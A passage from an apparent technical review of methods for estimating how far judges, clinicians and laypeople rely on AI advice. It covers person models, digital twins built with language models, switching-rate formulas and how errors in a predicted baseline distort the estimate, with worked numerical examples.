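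If the model let only *a*ⱼ vary, it would treat this judge as slightly harsher on everyone. If the AI recommends cash bail mainly for violent charges, the judge would then match the AI more often than the model predicts, and the formula would count the extra matches as reliance. Allowing personal slopes reduces this problem but does not remove it when the record is short. A short record may include few decisions about violent charges, so the model may still pull the judge's slope for those charges strongly towards the average.

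Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of this kind in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* They asked 25 US physicians to choose between two defensible recommendations in each of 50 clinical dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily. They had labelled each option by whether it promoted or violated each of four values: autonomy, acting in the patient's interest, avoiding harm, and justice. A physician's slope for autonomy measures how strongly their choices depend on whether an option promotes or violates autonomy.

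Fifty choices per physician were few for estimating four slopes. When Chandak and colleagues analysed each physician separately, they could rule out equal weights on the four values for only 11 of the 25. They also fitted a hierarchical model to everyone together. The average physician's weight on autonomy was higher in that model than in a single model fitted to the pooled votes, probably because a single curve fitted to people with different slopes is flatter than the typical person's own curve. A pooled model can therefore predict the group's votes well and still understate how strongly individual members respond to the facts.

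### Clinicians with short records

Medical records often contain many clinicians but few comparable decisions by each. In *Finding Regions of Heterogeneity in Decision-Making via Expected Conditional Covariance*, Lim, Ji and colleagues (2021) studied the first drug that doctors prescribed for type 2 diabetes. Their data covered 3,980 patients in 447 group practices, an average of fewer than nine per practice. If the judges' ratio of 20 applied here, the record of a practice with nine patients would get 31% of the weight.

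Lim and colleagues consider separate models unreliable with so few decisions, so they instead use a general model to predict whether a patient will get metformin, the standard drug, or an alternative. They then sort the practices into those that chose alternatives more often than predicted and those that chose them less often, and search for the kinds of patients on whom the two groups differ most. They sort the practices again using only those patients, and repeat the process until the result stops changing.

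The analysis included only the 176 practices with at least four patients, so that there was data for both fitting and testing. The practices differed most over patients with reduced kidney function, for whom doctors have traditionally considered metformin risky, and over some patients with good kidney function and no obvious reason to avoid the drug. Among patients held out for testing, the measure of disagreement was 0.092 for this set of patients, compared with an average of 0.051 for random sets of the same size.

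This shows where personal differences matter, though it does not predict what any one practice would decide. A baseline pooled heavily towards the average is most likely to be wrong for patients over whom practices disagree, while a general model may be nearly as good as a personal one for other patients. The method assumes that the recorded facts capture any relevant differences between the practices' patients. If one practice attracts sicker people in ways the data do not show, it will appear to have an unusual prescribing style.

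In *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill*, Ribers and Ullrich (2020) studied Danish clinics that had to decide whether to prescribe antibiotics for a suspected urinary infection before the laboratory result arrived. They had enough data to model each clinic separately only because they excluded clinics with short records. Of the 688 clinics in the data, they kept the 194 with at least 100 tests each. These clinics averaged about 219 tests.

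Even then, each clinic's model had only three parameters. One measures how accurately the clinic's doctors judge risk from a patient's background, another measures how accurately they read symptoms and quick tests, and the third measures how confident they must be of a bacterial infection before prescribing. A machine-learning model first condensed 1,215 variables about each patient into a single risk score, so the clinic's model did not have to estimate how each variable related to risk. On average, clinics prescribed when they judged the chance of infection to be above 56%, and this threshold had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points across clinics.

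Some of that spread is estimation error, because Ribers and Ullrich fitted each clinic separately. As with the judges' raw release rates, the clinics probably differ less than their estimates do. A hierarchical model could separate real differences from noise and include the clinics with fewer than 100 tests. But those clinics' estimates would depend more on the group, with the consequences for reliance described above.

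### A few types of decision-maker

Partial pooling usually assumes that people vary smoothly around one average. A *mixture model* instead assumes that there are a few distinct types. Suppose half of all judges are severe and release 50% of defendants, while the other half are lenient and release 90%. A new judge releases three of the first five defendants. A severe judge is about four times as likely to do this as a lenient one, so the new judge has an 81% chance of being severe. The mixture model therefore estimates a release rate of 58%. The partial-pooling formula, using the same average and variance, would give 65%.

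*Mix and Match* (Lu et al., 2024) applies this idea to AI advice. Each type of person in the model has its own rule for judging a case alone and for combining that judgement with the AI's recommendation. The person compares their own confidence with the AI's, weighs the penalty for being wrong, and accepts or rejects the advice with some probability. The model learns all of this from final decisions made with AI, without any record of unaided choices.

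Lu and colleagues tested the method on existing data from laypeople judging loan risk, diabetes and income. They compared it with six other methods, including standard machine learning.

| Task | Log loss, Mix and Match | Log loss, best other method | Accuracy, Mix and Match | Accuracy, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan risk | 0.491 | 0.515 | 63.2% | 64.6% |
| Diabetes | 0.413 | 0.446 | 77.0% | 75.4% |
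| Income | 0.656 | 0.704 | 80.5% | 82.6% |

Mix and Match had the lowest log loss on every task, but its probabilities for income were still poor. Assigning 50% to each outcome scores 0.693, and assigning 80.5% confidence to each of the model's predictions would have scored about 0.49.

The best-fitting version had two types in the diabetes and income tasks and three in the loan task. In the diabetes task, the larger type (74%) behaved as if mistakes had serious consequences and generally needed more confidence before accepting the advice. The other 26% accepted it more readily when confidence was low.

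The model assigns a mix of these types to each decision rather than to each person. For a new decision, it takes the mix from similar cases in its training data. It doesn't use information about who is deciding, so two people facing the same case and the same advice get the same prediction. Adapting the model to individuals would require estimating each person's mix of types from their own record.

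Lu and colleagues' model seemed to predict unaided judgements it had never been given. Earlier pilot studies for the loan and diabetes tasks had collected decisions made without AI. The model predicted these about as accurately as a model trained on other unaided decisions from the same pilots, and more accurately when that training set was small. If this held generally, researchers could estimate a baseline even where nobody had kept records from before the AI was introduced.

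But people who rely on the AI to very different degrees can make the same final decisions, as the example of the clinicians with 80 matches out of 100 showed. Mix and Match can tell these degrees of reliance apart only because it assumes a particular form for people's own judgements and for their response to the AI's confidence. If the AI is most confident on easy cases, people will agree with it more on those cases even if they ignore it. Lim and colleagues also point out that data cannot always determine a mixture when both the types and their decision rules are unknown. And the test on the pilot data used accuracy, which is a weak test of whether the probabilities were right. Using a record of the choices people made without AI is much safer than inferring those choices from their final decisions.

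### Language models as stand-ins for individuals

A language model has learned a great deal about how people behave, so it might need less data about a particular person. Researchers can ask it to play a doctor, or give it someone's earlier answers and ask it to respond as that person would. Many call the result a *digital twin*.

A language model playing a generic doctor does not reproduce the variety in real doctors' decisions. Chandak and colleagues put their 50 dilemmas to 12 models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, ten times each. In 82% of the cases, the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten. The physicians, who answered once each, were far more divided, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option got more than 70% of their votes. The models were no less consistent on the dilemmas that divided physicians most.

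Asking one model repeatedly is therefore a bad way to estimate a probability. If physicians split evenly and the model recommends the same treatment ten times, the resulting baseline is 100% or 0%, even though a randomly chosen physician has a 50% chance of agreeing with the AI. The results do not show that the models are more consistent than an individual physician, since no physician answered twice. The models differed from one another in their values about as much as the physicians did.

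#### Twins built from earlier answers

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct test of digital twins. The researchers made each twin by giving the language model GPT-4.1 one participant's answers to more than 500 earlier questions about personality, preferences, reasoning and background. The participants and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. Accuracy is one minus the average distance between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the scale, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83. The correlation shows whether people with higher answers also have twins with higher answers.

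| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no language model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The extra answers helped to rank people but hardly brought the twins' answers closer to each person's own. Changing the model and its settings raised the correlation to 0.23 at best. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the model's answers without personal information than to the person's. Peng and colleagues describe the twins' answers as overly "shrunk" towards the base model. Partial pooling also shrinks estimates, but it uses the data to set the amount and relies less on the group as a person's record grows, which a language model is not guaranteed to do.

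The twins also tended to be more knowledgeable and rational than the people they simulated, which would bias an estimate of reliance. Suppose a doctor working alone is right in 70% of cases, the AI is always right, and the doctor adopts its answer in 70% of the cases where they would have disagreed. The doctor will then agree with the AI 91% of the time. If the doctor's twin is right in 90% of cases, the estimated rate of adopting the AI's answer after disagreement will be (0.91 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 10%, instead of 70%.

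Twins can get the average right and still predict individuals' answers very poorly. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, reconstructed 12 behavioural experiments using twins from the same project, built with GPT-4.1-mini. In one experiment, rewording a question changed people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.94, which is reasonably close. But among participants who saw the same wording, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only 0.003. The median correlation across the 12 experiments was 0.028. Wang and colleagues note that a sample of real answers can correct the twins' average error but cannot supply information the twins lack about who differs from the average.

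*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of personality from people's writing, found that models often had a low average error just by predicting scores near the typical ones. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), Binz, Akata and colleagues assembled experiments with 208,021 participants. Adding details such as age, education and questionnaire scores barely changed how well models predicted individual responses, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. Because the transcripts cover whole experimental sessions, the models may already have had most of the useful information in these details from a participant's earlier responses.

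Binz and colleagues also found that training a language model to be a helpful assistant makes it worse at predicting people's behaviour. By contrast, Centaur, a model trained further on human choices, predicted behaviour in new experiments better than its base model did. An ordinary chatbot is probably a poor starting point, then, for modelling a particular person.

Results are better when the new questions resemble the old ones. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 members of a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 questions held back from it. The best accuracy was 78.8%. The best correlation was 0.59, three times the average correlation that Peng and colleagues found, but the two studies used different questions, so the gap does not show that the twins were better. The form of the personal information also matters. Kinzinger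 and Hartmann got higher accuracy from raw past answers than from a written summary of the person. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) selected the earlier answers relevant to each new question, which raised one small model's rate of exact matches from 57% to 62%.

None of these studies gave a model hundreds of one professional's past decisions and asked it to predict the next decision of the same kind, which is what a predicted baseline requires. That task may be easier than predicting answers to unfamiliar survey questions. For now, the safest use of a language model is as one input to a hierarchical model. If *L* is the log odds that the language model gives to cash bail, the analyst can fit

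ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = *a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ*L*

to the judges' earlier unaided decisions. A slope near zero means that *L* does not help to predict that judge, and a slope below 1 tones down overconfident probabilities. It is also best to choose a language model unrelated to the AI that gives the advice. Otherwise the two may make the same mistakes, and the baseline would include agreement that the judge would never have reached alone.

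## From predicted choices to an estimate of reliance

A person model predicts what someone would choose alone, but measuring reliance also requires an assumption about how advice changes that choice. The simplest assumption is that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it and switch to the AI's answer with some probability when it differs. The switching-rate formula applies this assumption to averages. Tejeda and colleagues apply it to one answer at a time, so the switching probability can depend on how confident the person and the AI are.

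### Adding up the possible unaided answers

Their participants sorted blurred photographs into 16 categories, such as dog, cat and truck. The first part of the method is an *item-response model*, which treats each photograph like an exam question. If *c* is the chance that a person labels a photograph correctly without help, then

ln(*c* / (1 − *c*)) = *k* × ability − difficulty,

where *k* measures how sharply the photograph separates able people from less able ones. Someone with an ability of 1, facing a photograph with a difficulty of 0.6 and a *k* of 1, has a 60% chance of being right. A typical participant has an ability of about 0 and would have a 35% chance. The model assumes that people who get a photograph wrong are equally likely to give any of the 15 wrong labels, so each has a probability of 2.7% in this example.

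No participant saw the same photograph twice, so the model estimates a photograph's difficulty from the labels of other people, typically about 15, who labelled it without the AI. It estimates a person's ability from the photographs that person labelled without the AI.

The second part is the switching probability, *s*, which can differ for each combination of the person's confidence (three levels), the AI's confidence (four levels) and the classifier (the image-recognition system that gives the advice). The confidence a person would have had without advice is also unobserved, so the model infers it from *c*. People generally report higher confidence when they are more likely to be right, and the model estimates how closely each person's confidence follows this pattern.

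Suppose the photograph shows a dog, the person has a 60% chance of recognising it alone, and *s* is 50%. If the AI answers "dog", the person can give the same answer either because they would have said "dog" anyway (60%) or because they would have said something else and switched (40% × 50% = 20%). The chance of a match is therefore 80%, and the analyst doesn't need to know which of the two happened. This is the earlier sum *p* + (1 − *p*)*s* for one photograph, where *p* is the chance that the person would have given the AI's answer unaided. If the AI wrongly answers "cat", *p* is 2.7%, and the chance of a match is 0.027 + 0.973 × 0.5, or 51%.

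| Final answer | If the AI answers "dog" (right) | If the AI answers "cat" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 80% | 30% |
| Cat | 1% | 51% |
| Any other label | 19% | 19% |

Fitting the model essentially means finding the values of *s* that make people's actual answers most probable. If the AI is correct on 100 photographs like this one and 80 answers match it, the best value is 50%, the same as the simple formula gives. But the model can use photographs of different difficulty more efficiently. If someone has a 95% chance of being right alone, their chance of matching a correct AI is between 95% and 100% whatever *s* is, so their answer provides little information about reliance. If they have a 20% chance, the range is 20% to 100%, so their answer provides more.

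Modelling how difficult each case is also avoids mistaking agreement on easy cases for reliance on a confident AI. This mistake is a risk here because participants' unaided confidence correlated with the AI's confidence at between 0.28 and 0.47, depending on the classifier.

The assumption about wrong labels is more doubtful. A blurred dog may look like a cat to both people and the AI. Suppose 30% of people would call it a cat unaided, and 30% of the rest switch when the AI says "cat". The share answering "cat" is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 51%. A model that puts the unaided share at 2.7% will attribute almost all of this to the advice and estimate *s* at about 50% instead of 30%. The unaided answers to each photograph would show whether people share the AI's mistakes, although 15 answers per photograph give only a rough idea.

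Tejeda and colleagues also simplified the model fitting. For each aided photograph, they worked out the person's most likely unaided answer and treated it as if the person had given it, instead of adding up the possible answers. As with guessing a single outcome for each scan, this leaves no open cases when the AI is right and the correct label is also the person's most likely answer, so the estimate depends mainly on photographs the AI gets wrong. If people accept good advice more readily than bad advice, as Berger and colleagues found, the estimate will be too low. This may be one reason the fitted model somewhat underpredicted how much the AI improved people's accuracy on photographs left out of the fit. Tejeda and colleagues say that one joint fit is possible in theory, and it would be the better choice for anyone reusing the method.

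### Comparing inferred and observed switching

The main test of the method used two groups. Sixty people received concurrent advice in four rounds, each with 48 photographs shown with the AI's answer and 16 shown without it. Another 75 people received sequential advice on 192 photographs, answering each one alone and then again after seeing the AI's answer. Both groups learned the correct label after each photograph. Each participant worked with one of three classifiers. Final accuracy with advice was similar in the two groups.

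| Classifier | Concurrent advice | Sequential advice |
|---|---|---|
| A (less accurate than people) | 57% | 56% |
| B (about as accurate) | 62% | 61% |
| C (more accurate) | 68% | 65% |

Statistical tests gave no evidence that the arrangement affected accuracy, but with 20 to 25 people per classifier, they could have missed a modest effect.

Tejeda and colleagues inferred switching rates for the concurrent group and counted them in the sequential group. Both sets of rates were higher when people were unsure, when the AI was confident, and when the classifier was more accurate, though the rates differed somewhat between the groups.

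The first of these patterns is the weakest evidence for the method, because the researchers had forced the inferred rates to follow a fixed order across the three levels of the person's own confidence. They did this because few people chose "medium" confidence. The model inferred the other two patterns correctly without such a constraint.

This is good evidence that the method can recover how a *group's* reliance varies. It does not show that the model correctly inferred any one person's hidden answers, because Tejeda and colleagues observed switching in one group and inferred it in another. The model could infer that a participant switched on the dog and kept their own answer on the truck, when the reverse was true, and still produce the right averages. Answering first might also change how people use advice. The two groups' true rates would then differ, and close agreement between the observed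 and inferred rates would be partly luck.

A stricter test could use the sequential group alone. The analyst would fit the item-response model to each person's first answers on some photographs, hide their first answers on the rest, and use the final answers on those to estimate how often that person switched. Comparing the estimated switching rates with the recorded ones would show how well the method works for each person.

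Estimates for individuals are likely to be much less certain than those for groups. Tejeda and colleagues had to estimate 12 switching probabilities for each concurrent participant, one for each combination of the participant's confidence and the AI's. Each participant saw 192 photographs with advice, an average of 16 per combination, and many of these provide little information about switching because the participant would probably have agreed with the AI anyway. Tejeda and colleagues used partial pooling to address this.

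Researchers can use the estimates to judge whether people relied on the AI well. Tejeda and colleagues kept people's inferred unaided accuracy and confidence fixed and simulated many random sets of switching probabilities. The average participant's set gave higher accuracy than 97% of the random ones for classifier A, 87% for B and 92% for C. Tejeda and colleagues suggest that people did so well because they are experts at recognising everyday objects and found out the right answer after each decision. Both advantages are weaker for a judge deciding on bail.

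### From a mixed session to old records

The baseline in this experiment came from 64 photographs that each person classified without AI, mixed into the same session as the aided ones, rather than from old records. *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, by Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, used the same blocks and the same 256 photographs with 132 people.

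The baseline is unusually trustworthy because people had little time to change between the unaided and aided answers, the photographs they saw with advice were chosen at random, and other participants had labelled the same photographs without the AI. A hospital that displays AI results with every scan has no unaided readings of its new scans, so the analyst has to predict their difficulty from recorded facts. The hospital could get some unaided readings by asking a few radiologists to read a random sample of new scans with the AI turned off.

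The item-response model also requires a correct answer, which a custody or bail decision may not have. But an analyst can replace that model with any person model that gives the probability of each choice. For a violent charge and one missed court date, the bail rule predicted a 62% chance that the judge would order cash bail. If the AI recommends cash bail and *s* is 50%, the chance that the judge's decision matches the recommendation is 0.62 + 0.38 × 0.5 = 81%. If it recommends release, the chance is 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.5 = 69%. The analyst then finds the value of *s* that best fits the decisions the judge made with AI.

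The switching probability may also need to vary with which option the AI recommends. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) asked laypeople to screen photographs for skin cancer and found that their willingness to switch depended on their first answer. People preferred false alarms to missed cancers. A judge might similarly switch in 60% of cases when the AI recommends the harsher option and 20% when it recommends the milder one. If 30 of the judge's 40 open cases involve a harsher recommendation, the overall rate is 50%. If only 10 do, it is 30%, although the judge's habits are the same. It is therefore worth reporting the two rates separately.

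### Advice that changes how people weigh the facts

Advice may also affect a decision without replacing one answer with another. Li, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, model it as changing how much weight a person gives to the facts of the case. Their participants judged whether patients had diabetes from six facts, including age, body mass index and blood glucose. Without advice, participants weigh these facts as in the bail rule. Advice shifts the total:

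new total = old total ± AI's confidence × (sum of each fact × its shift).

The sign is plus if the AI's answer is "diabetes" and minus if it is "no diabetes". The shifts are positive for someone who trusts the AI and negative for someone who distrusts it.

For example, a participant whose old total for a patient is 0.3 has a 57% chance of saying "diabetes". In this simplified example, only two facts matter, with values of 0.8 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI predicts "diabetes" with 90% confidence, but the participant distrusts it and has a shift of −0.5 for each fact. The new total is 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.6) = −0.33, which gives a 42% chance. The participant was leaning towards "diabetes" and now leans against it *because* the AI also predicted it. This cannot happen under simple switching, where nobody leaves an answer that matches the AI's.

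The weighting account also covers help without a recommendation. In one version of the experiment, participants saw only which two facts had most influenced the AI. Suppose the highlighted facts alone would give a 73% chance of saying "diabetes", the other facts alone would give 18%, and all of them together would give 38%. Li and colleagues model the advised decision as a weighted average of the first two figures. If the highlighted facts get 70% of the weight, the chance is 0.7 × 73% + 0.3 × 18%, or about 57%, which makes "diabetes" the likely answer even though the participant saw no recommendation.

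This part of the model is awkward for measuring reliance because it cannot represent a participant who ignores the highlighting. No single weight makes the average equal the unaided probability for every patient.

Li and colleagues collected usable data from 202 people, who judged 30 patients each. Fifty received concurrent advice, 53 sequential advice, and 46 only the highlighted facts. The other 53 worked alone, and the researchers used their answers to estimate how people weigh the facts without AI. They then estimated each advised participant's shifts from half of that person's answers and predicted the other half.

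| Type of help | Log loss, weighting model | Log loss, best other method | Accuracy, weighting model | Accuracy, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrent advice | 0.435 | 0.522 | 80.0% | 76.8% |
| Sequential advice | 0.413 | 0.446 | 82.5% | 81.2% |
| Highlighted facts only | 0.563 | 0.549 | 71.5% | 72.8% |

The results for concurrent advice are clearly better, but most of the competing methods were general-purpose and had to learn everything about a participant from about 15 answers. Li and colleagues did not test Tejeda and colleagues' model. The closest competitor, an earlier model in which people weigh the advantages and disadvantages of accepting the recommendation, had a log loss of 0.573. The comparison also concerns final decisions, and a model can predict those well while misjudging how much they reflect the person's own judgement and how much the AI's influence.

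That division is a particular concern when nobody records a first answer. With sequential advice, the model uses the participant's first answer on each case to adjust the baseline. The researchers used no unaided answers from the other two advised groups, so those participants share one baseline estimated from the people who worked alone. That baseline predicted unaided decisions with 67.3% accuracy. Because the AI was right 87% of the time, someone who is unusually good at the task will agree with it more than the shared baseline predicts, and the model can attribute the extra agreement only to the AI's influence.

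This could account for one of the study's findings. Participants who did best on a short test of reflective thinking appeared to be more influenced by concurrent advice than the others. Li and colleagues suggest that these participants noticed how accurate the AI was, but the same participants may instead have been better at judging the cases. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups when participants answered first and the AI then contradicted them, which is the situation that shows switching most directly. Having each participant judge a few cases without AI would help to separate the two explanations.

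### Leaving an answer that the AI shares

The main assumption of simple switching holds up well in experiments that record people's answers before they see the AI's. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) had 81 people choose among three diagnoses for a described patient, then played a scripted AI recommendation and let them choose again. People changed their answer in 45.7% of trials when the AI disagreed with them and in 1.2% when it agreed. Dermatologists behaved similarly in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*. When their first diagnosis was wrong, they abandoned it in about 1% of cases if the AI had made the same diagnosis, and switched to the AI's diagnosis in 46% if it was correct.

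If people would usually agree with the AI anyway, the estimate can be noticeably too low even when they abandon only 1.2% of the answers they share with it. Suppose a clinician would have agreed with the AI on 90 of 100 scans without seeing its answers, and matches it on 92 after seeing them. The formula divides the 2 extra matches by the 10 scans on which they would have disagreed, which gives 20%. But if the clinician abandons 1.2% of the 90 shared answers, about 3.1 of the other 10 must have switched to the AI's answer, so the true rate is 31%.

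People may also abandon shared answers more often under concurrent advice, when they have not yet committed to an answer. *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) reports five studies in which people who saw advice before forming an opinion adjusted away from it, and fewer of their estimates ended up close to the advice than when people answered first. An estimate on a scale can shift without changing a diagnosis, so the effect on yes-or-no decisions might be small. Still, the reassuring figure of 1.2% comes from a setup in which people answer before seeing advice, so their unaided decisions do not need to be predicted.

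Tejeda and colleagues' model cannot represent such people, because *s* cannot fall below zero. Someone who ignores the AI and someone who reacts against it can both get an estimate near zero. The simple formula is more informative here because it gives a negative number when agreement falls below the predicted baseline. An analyst should report negative estimates as they are. Rounding them up to zero hides any reaction against the advice. It also makes average reliance look positive when the true rate is zero and the estimates vary only by chance.

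### Looking again

A person who disagrees with the AI may re-examine the case. In Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' experiment, people took longer to decide after the AI contradicted them. *Automated decision aids* (2023) compared aided and unaided decisions in a simulated air traffic control task. When participants gave the right answer despite wrong advice, they were slower than on matched decisions without an aid. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) showed people X-rays with advice labelled as coming from an AI or from other participants. In the first experiment, people took 90 milliseconds longer to respond when the advice was labelled as the AI's, but the label made no clear difference to how often they agreed. Advice can therefore change how carefully people examine a case without changing how often they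 agree with the advice.

A person who looks at a case again can arrive at the AI's answer for reasons that have little to do with trusting the AI. Suppose someone would label 60 of 100 photographs correctly alone, and the AI labels all 100 correctly. On the other 40, the person accepts the AI's answer 10 times and looks again 30 times, finding the right answer on 10 of those. The person's final labels then match the AI's on 80 photographs, so the estimated switching rate is 20 out of 40, or 50%, but the person accepted the AI's answer without looking again on only 10 of those 40, or 25%.

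When the AI is wrong, looking again can instead turn a mistake that the person shared with the AI into a correct answer, which lowers the agreement rate and the estimated reliance. Someone who just works harder whenever advice appears will therefore seem to accept good advice and resist bad advice. An analyst could mistake this pattern for skill at judging when to trust the AI.

The advice caused the extra 10 matches, and they count as reliance under the definition used by Guo and colleagues. A hospital should include them if it wants to know how the software affects diagnoses, but exclude them if it wants to know whether its doctors defer to the software. Final decisions alone, however, are not enough to identify which matches came from deference.

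With more than two options, a second look can produce a third answer. Someone might think "dog", see the AI's "cat", look again and settle on "bear". Tejeda and colleagues' model allows only the person's own answer or the AI's, so it assumes that "bear" was the unaided answer. The model correctly doesn't count this as a switch to the AI, but it wrongly assumes that the advice had no influence. Counting every change of answer can overstate how often people adopt the AI's answer. The 45.7% in Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' experiment includes any switches to the third diagnosis. If a fifth of the changes had been to that diagnosis, people would have adopted the AI's answer in only about 37% of the trials in which it contradicted them.

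### Deciding only once

The most basic objection is that someone who sees the advice immediately may never form an answer of their own. Guo and colleagues find it hard to conceive of reliance unless people can make their own prediction about each case. But people who are able to decide alone do not necessarily do so when the AI's answer is on the screen.

*Evidence accumulation models* describe how advice could affect a decision without a separate first choice. In these models, evidence builds up for each possible answer, and the person chooses the first answer to reach a threshold. According to *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026), advice can make evidence build up faster for the recommended answer or more slowly for its rival. Researchers measure both effects against blocks without advice.

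Suppose someone is deciding whether two aircraft are on course to fly too close together, and chooses an answer once the evidence for it reaches one unit. Evidence for "conflict" grows by 1.0 unit per second and evidence for "no conflict" by 1.2. Ignoring random variation, the person answers "no conflict" after 0.83 seconds. Now an aid recommends "conflict". If this raises the rate for "conflict" to 1.3, the person answers "conflict" after 0.77 seconds. If it instead lowers the rate for "no conflict" to 0.9, the person answers "conflict" after 1.0 second. In both cases the advice changes the decision, but the person never chooses "no conflict" and then reconsiders. The final answer is also the same, so only the response time distinguishes the two processes.

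How people use an aid seems to depend on how reliable it is. In *Automated decision aids*, participants mostly treated an aid that was right 75% of the time as an advisor. When the aid was right 95% of the time, they used its advice directly as evidence in their decisions. The idea that people form a view and then compare it with the advice may therefore fit least well when they rely on the aid most.

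The switching rate is still meaningful under this objection, but in a narrower sense. The person would still have answered "no conflict" if the aid had been off, so the unaided choice remains well defined and a person model can still predict it. *s* is then the share of decisions that the advice changed, whether or not anyone changed their mind. A finding such as "people switch more when they are unsure of their own answer" becomes harder to interpret, because they may not have had an answer to be unsure of. It might only mean that advice has more effect when the evidence is weak.

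In the extreme case, a person copies the AI without looking at the case themselves. Suppose a clinician does this on 30 randomly chosen scans out of 100, and reads the other 70 as if the AI were off. If the clinician would have agreed with the AI on 60 of the 100 scans anyway, copying changes about 12 decisions. The switching rate is then 12 of the 40 scans on which they would have disagreed, or 30%. This matches the share of scans copied only because those scans were chosen at random. If the clinician had copied the AI only on scans where they would have agreed with it anyway, the switching rate would be zero, even though they had not looked at 30 of the scans.

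## How errors in the predicted choice distort the reliance estimate

The analyst calculates the switching rate from a person model's predictions, some of which will be wrong. How much these errors distort the rate depends mostly on what kind of errors they are. The rate can be accurate even if the model mispredicts many individual choices, and badly wrong even if it mispredicts few.

### A baseline that is too high or too low

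For example, the clinician who matches the AI on 80 of 100 scans would have matched it on 60 without seeing its answers, so the true switching rate is 50%. The formula gives (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 60% if the person model estimates *p* at 50%, and (0.8 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7) = 33% if it estimates *p* at 70%.

The two errors in the baseline are the same size, but one moves the estimate by 10 points and the other by 17. To see why, consider the open cases in which the person does *not* switch. They make up 1 − *A* of all cases, which the analyst observes directly, so only the number of open cases can be wrong. Writing *p̂* for the predicted baseline,

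1 − estimated *s* = (1 − *A*) / (1 − *p̂*) = (1 − true *s*) × (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p̂*).

A given error in *p̂* therefore distorts the estimate more when there are few open cases. The next table shows how a 5-point error changes the estimate when the true switching rate is 50%.

| Would have agreed anyway | Estimate if the baseline is 5 points too low | Estimate if the baseline is 5 points too high |
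|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 43% |
| 80% | 60% | 33% |
| 90% | 67% | 0% |

A given error in the baseline distorts the reliance estimate most for people who rely on the AI least. Someone who always adopts the AI's answer has an agreement rate of 100%, so the formula gives 100% whatever the baseline is. Someone who ignores the AI and would agree with it in 60% of cases gets an estimate of 20% instead of 0% if the baseline is 10 points too low.

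Errors that cancel out in the average baseline still distort the average switching rate. If the model gives half of a group of identical clinicians a baseline of 50% and the other half 70%, their estimated switching rates average 47%, although the baselines average the correct 60%. When only the group's reliance matters, averaging the baselines first and applying the formula once works better.

In the Wisconsin bail trial, the switching rate was about 19%, with a control group as the baseline. If the baseline had come from a person model instead, an average prediction 3 points too low would have raised the estimate to 26%, and one 3 points too high would have lowered it to 10%. When the advice has a small effect, a person model's average prediction has to be accurate to within a point or two.

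*Measuring human capital with social media data and machine learning*, which predicts education levels from Twitter data, notes that machine-learning models typically overestimate low values and underestimate high ones. A person model with this error will give unusually severe and unusually lenient judges baselines that are too close to the average, creating the same false differences in reliance that partial pooling can produce.

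### Counting predictions as if they were answers

An analyst who estimates reliance case by case from predicted answers, instead of using averages, can get a high estimate even when the person did not rely on the AI at all. In this method, the analyst selects the cases in which the person model predicts disagreement with the AI and counts how often the person's final answer matched the AI's. Researchers use the same method when they have recorded people's first answers and don't need to predict them.

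Suppose a person faces 400 cases with two options each and ignores the AI, but their own choice matches the AI's answer in 280 of them (70%). Suppose also that the person model is right 77.5% of the time, as Ma and colleagues' decision trees were on new guesses, and that it is right equally often whether or not the person's own choice matches the AI's answer.

| | Model predicts agreement | Model predicts disagreement | Total |
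|---|---|---|---|
| Person's own choice matches the AI | 217 | 63 | 280 |
| Person's own choice differs from the AI | 27 | 93 | 120 |
| Total | 244 | 156 | 400 |

The model predicts disagreement with the AI in 156 cases, and the final decision matches the AI in 63 of those. All 63 are prediction errors, but counting them as switches makes it appear that the person switched 40% of the time.

If the person does switch sometimes, the count overstates how often they switch. Only 93 of the 156 predicted disagreements (60%) are real, and the other 40% look like switches whatever the person does. The apparent switching rate is therefore 40% + 60% × *s*, where *s* is the true rate, so a true rate of 50% appears as 70%.

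#### Correcting the count

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when their records wrongly classify who was exposed to a hazard. According to *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio*, Barron presented a solution called the matrix method in 1977. The idea is to write the observed counts in terms of the true ones and solve for the latter. If *a* is the model's accuracy, the share of cases in which it predicts agreement is

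*p̂* = *a* × *p* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*),

because predicted agreements consist of real agreements that the model gets right and real disagreements that it gets wrong. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*p̂* − (1 − *a*)) / (2*a* − 1).

In the illustration, *p̂* is 244/400, or 61%, so *p* = (0.61 − 0.225) / 0.55 = 70%. The observed agreement rate is also 70%, so the corrected switching rate is zero.

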